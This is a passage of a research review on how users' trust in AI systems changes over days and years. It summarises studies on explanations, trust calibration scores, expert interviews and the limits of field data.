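Unlike the chatbot and code studies, *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) examined explanations, with 171 people over seven days. Participants studied texts for quizzes with the help of a system called PLANT, which recommended passages to focus on. The researchers secretly produced the recommendations themselves so they could decide when the system failed. Between groups, they varied whether PLANT made a faulty recommendation after a run of good ones and whether explanations of how it worked were available.

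The fault lowered trust significantly, even though the system had already proved reliable. Another group used the system over the same week without a fault, and comparing the two groups gives much better evidence that the fault caused the drop than a trend within one group would. Trust seemed to recover faster when explanations were available, even among people who had not opened them, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the offer of an explanation may reassure people more than its content does. That would fit the evidence from single sessions that many users barely read explanations.

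In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva had 103 people use an image classifier with explanations for three days. They measured how useful people found the explanations, what emotions they felt, and how much they trusted and relied on the system. Over the three days, perceived usefulness became a weaker predictor of trust and reliance, and trust became a weaker predictor of reliance. The link with emotion stayed about the same.

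Bernardo and Seva conclude that designers of systems for longer use should prioritize the emotional effect of explanations, but the evidence does not support so strong a recommendation. It consists of statistical links between measures, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to how explanations work, such as people settling into giving similar answers every day. An explanation that makes users feel good would also raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one.

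### Comparing trust with reliability at every step

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that tries to track a user's trust and the AI's reliability together. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, and their sessions produced 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer could add instructions to a participant's prompt to make the chatbot introduce a flaw, correct one or add an explanation.

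At each step, the software calculated two scores from 0 to 1. The trust score depended mostly on whether the participant had accepted the chatbot's answer, and partly on ratings. The reliability score depended on the observer's notes about flaws and improvements, so it reflects the observer's judgement rather than measured accuracy. For every task, it started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark.

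The early steps of one session in the legal task show how the scores behave:

| Step | What the observer did | Reliability score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.925 | 0.658 |
| 3 | Introduced a flaw | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| 4 | – | 0.730 | 0.876 |
| 5 | Introduced another flaw | 0.492 | 0.876 |
| 6 | – | 0.492 | 0.650 |

At step 5, the participant appears to trust the chatbot far too much because the two scores changed at different times. The reliability score changed when the observer introduced the flaw, before the participant had seen the answer. Her trust score could change only after she had rated the answer, so her response appears at step 6. A system that reacted to the gap at step 5 would have warned her about over-trust before she could notice the flaw.

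Even allowing for this delay, the trust score did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. Participants may have missed these 16 or thought them unimportant. The score may also be too crude to register a small loss of trust, since a participant who has doubts but still accepts the answer scores much the same as one who has none.

Added explanations that left the answer unchanged raised the trust score in 7 of 10 cases. Corrections raised it in 5 of 9 and lowered it in 3, perhaps because some corrections revealed a flaw the participant had missed. When trust was higher than reliability, corrections narrowed the gap in all 6 cases, while the added explanations did so in 1 of 4. Much of this difference follows automatically from counting every correction, but none of these explanations, as new evidence of reliability.

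A standard warning to check the output carefully had little visible effect. When people whose trust was too high saw only this warning, their trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Ding and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures caused a change in trust. The observer chose when to intervene, there was no comparison group, and participants could see the scores on their screens.

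### Experts with years of experience

Kahr and colleagues, whose laboratory studies used legal cases, also interviewed experts who had worked with an AI planning system in logistics for several years (*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, 2025). These experts could point to the system's flaws but had come to trust it anyway. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system had disrupted their trust by making the system harder to understand and control. In Wang and Yin's experiments, by contrast, a single announced update had no reliable overall effect on trust when only the explanations changed. An update can undo more of what users have learned about a system when they have worked with it for years than when they have seen 15 predictions.

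To protect their colleagues' well-being, the experts sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct, since even the most efficient plan can be too demanding for a driver. In a log of the system's use, these overrides would look like under-reliance, although they had nothing to do with doubts about accuracy. Interviews can reveal reasons that logs miss. But interviews depend on memory, and people who distrusted the system from the start may have left or stopped using it, so the interviews cannot show that experience caused the growth in trust.

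Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, also includes an experiment in which participants planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks, while its performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance changed differently over time, and some early experiences had a lasting effect on reliance. Familiarity made participants more tolerant of errors, whereas bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' short experiment were slow to recover after a run of errors. Kahr cautions that such tolerance is not always appropriate.

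### What field data lack

The most serious gap in these observations is the lack of a right answer to compare users' decisions against. Without one, nobody can say whether a reviewer who approves more code is better calibrated or more careless. Some kinds of use, such as advice about a friendship, have no right answer. In others, such as the logistics experts' decisions, the right answer depends on what the user is trying to achieve.

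Field records also rarely show what users read. A log can record an approval and its time but not whether the reviewer opened an explanation or even looked at the code, so none of the field data described here can show how a sequence of explanations affects trust. The studies that followed explanations for several days used tasks the researchers had set up.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of controlled trials that last for weeks. These trials can isolate the effect of one chatbot feature, but participants have to use the chatbot on a schedule, they know they are being recorded, and they often drop out. They may behave differently from people who open a chatbot when they need it.

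A field trial can keep some experimental control and some realism. *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes one in which gig drivers received work schedules from an AI tool that presented the uncertainty of its estimates in different ways. Drivers rated their trust when they first saw a schedule, before acting on it, and again each day. The researchers avoided stressing that AI had produced the schedules, so that ratings would be less likely to reflect opinions about AI in general. Even in this trial, a driver who follows the schedule finds out how the day went, but not how it would have gone if she had ignored it.
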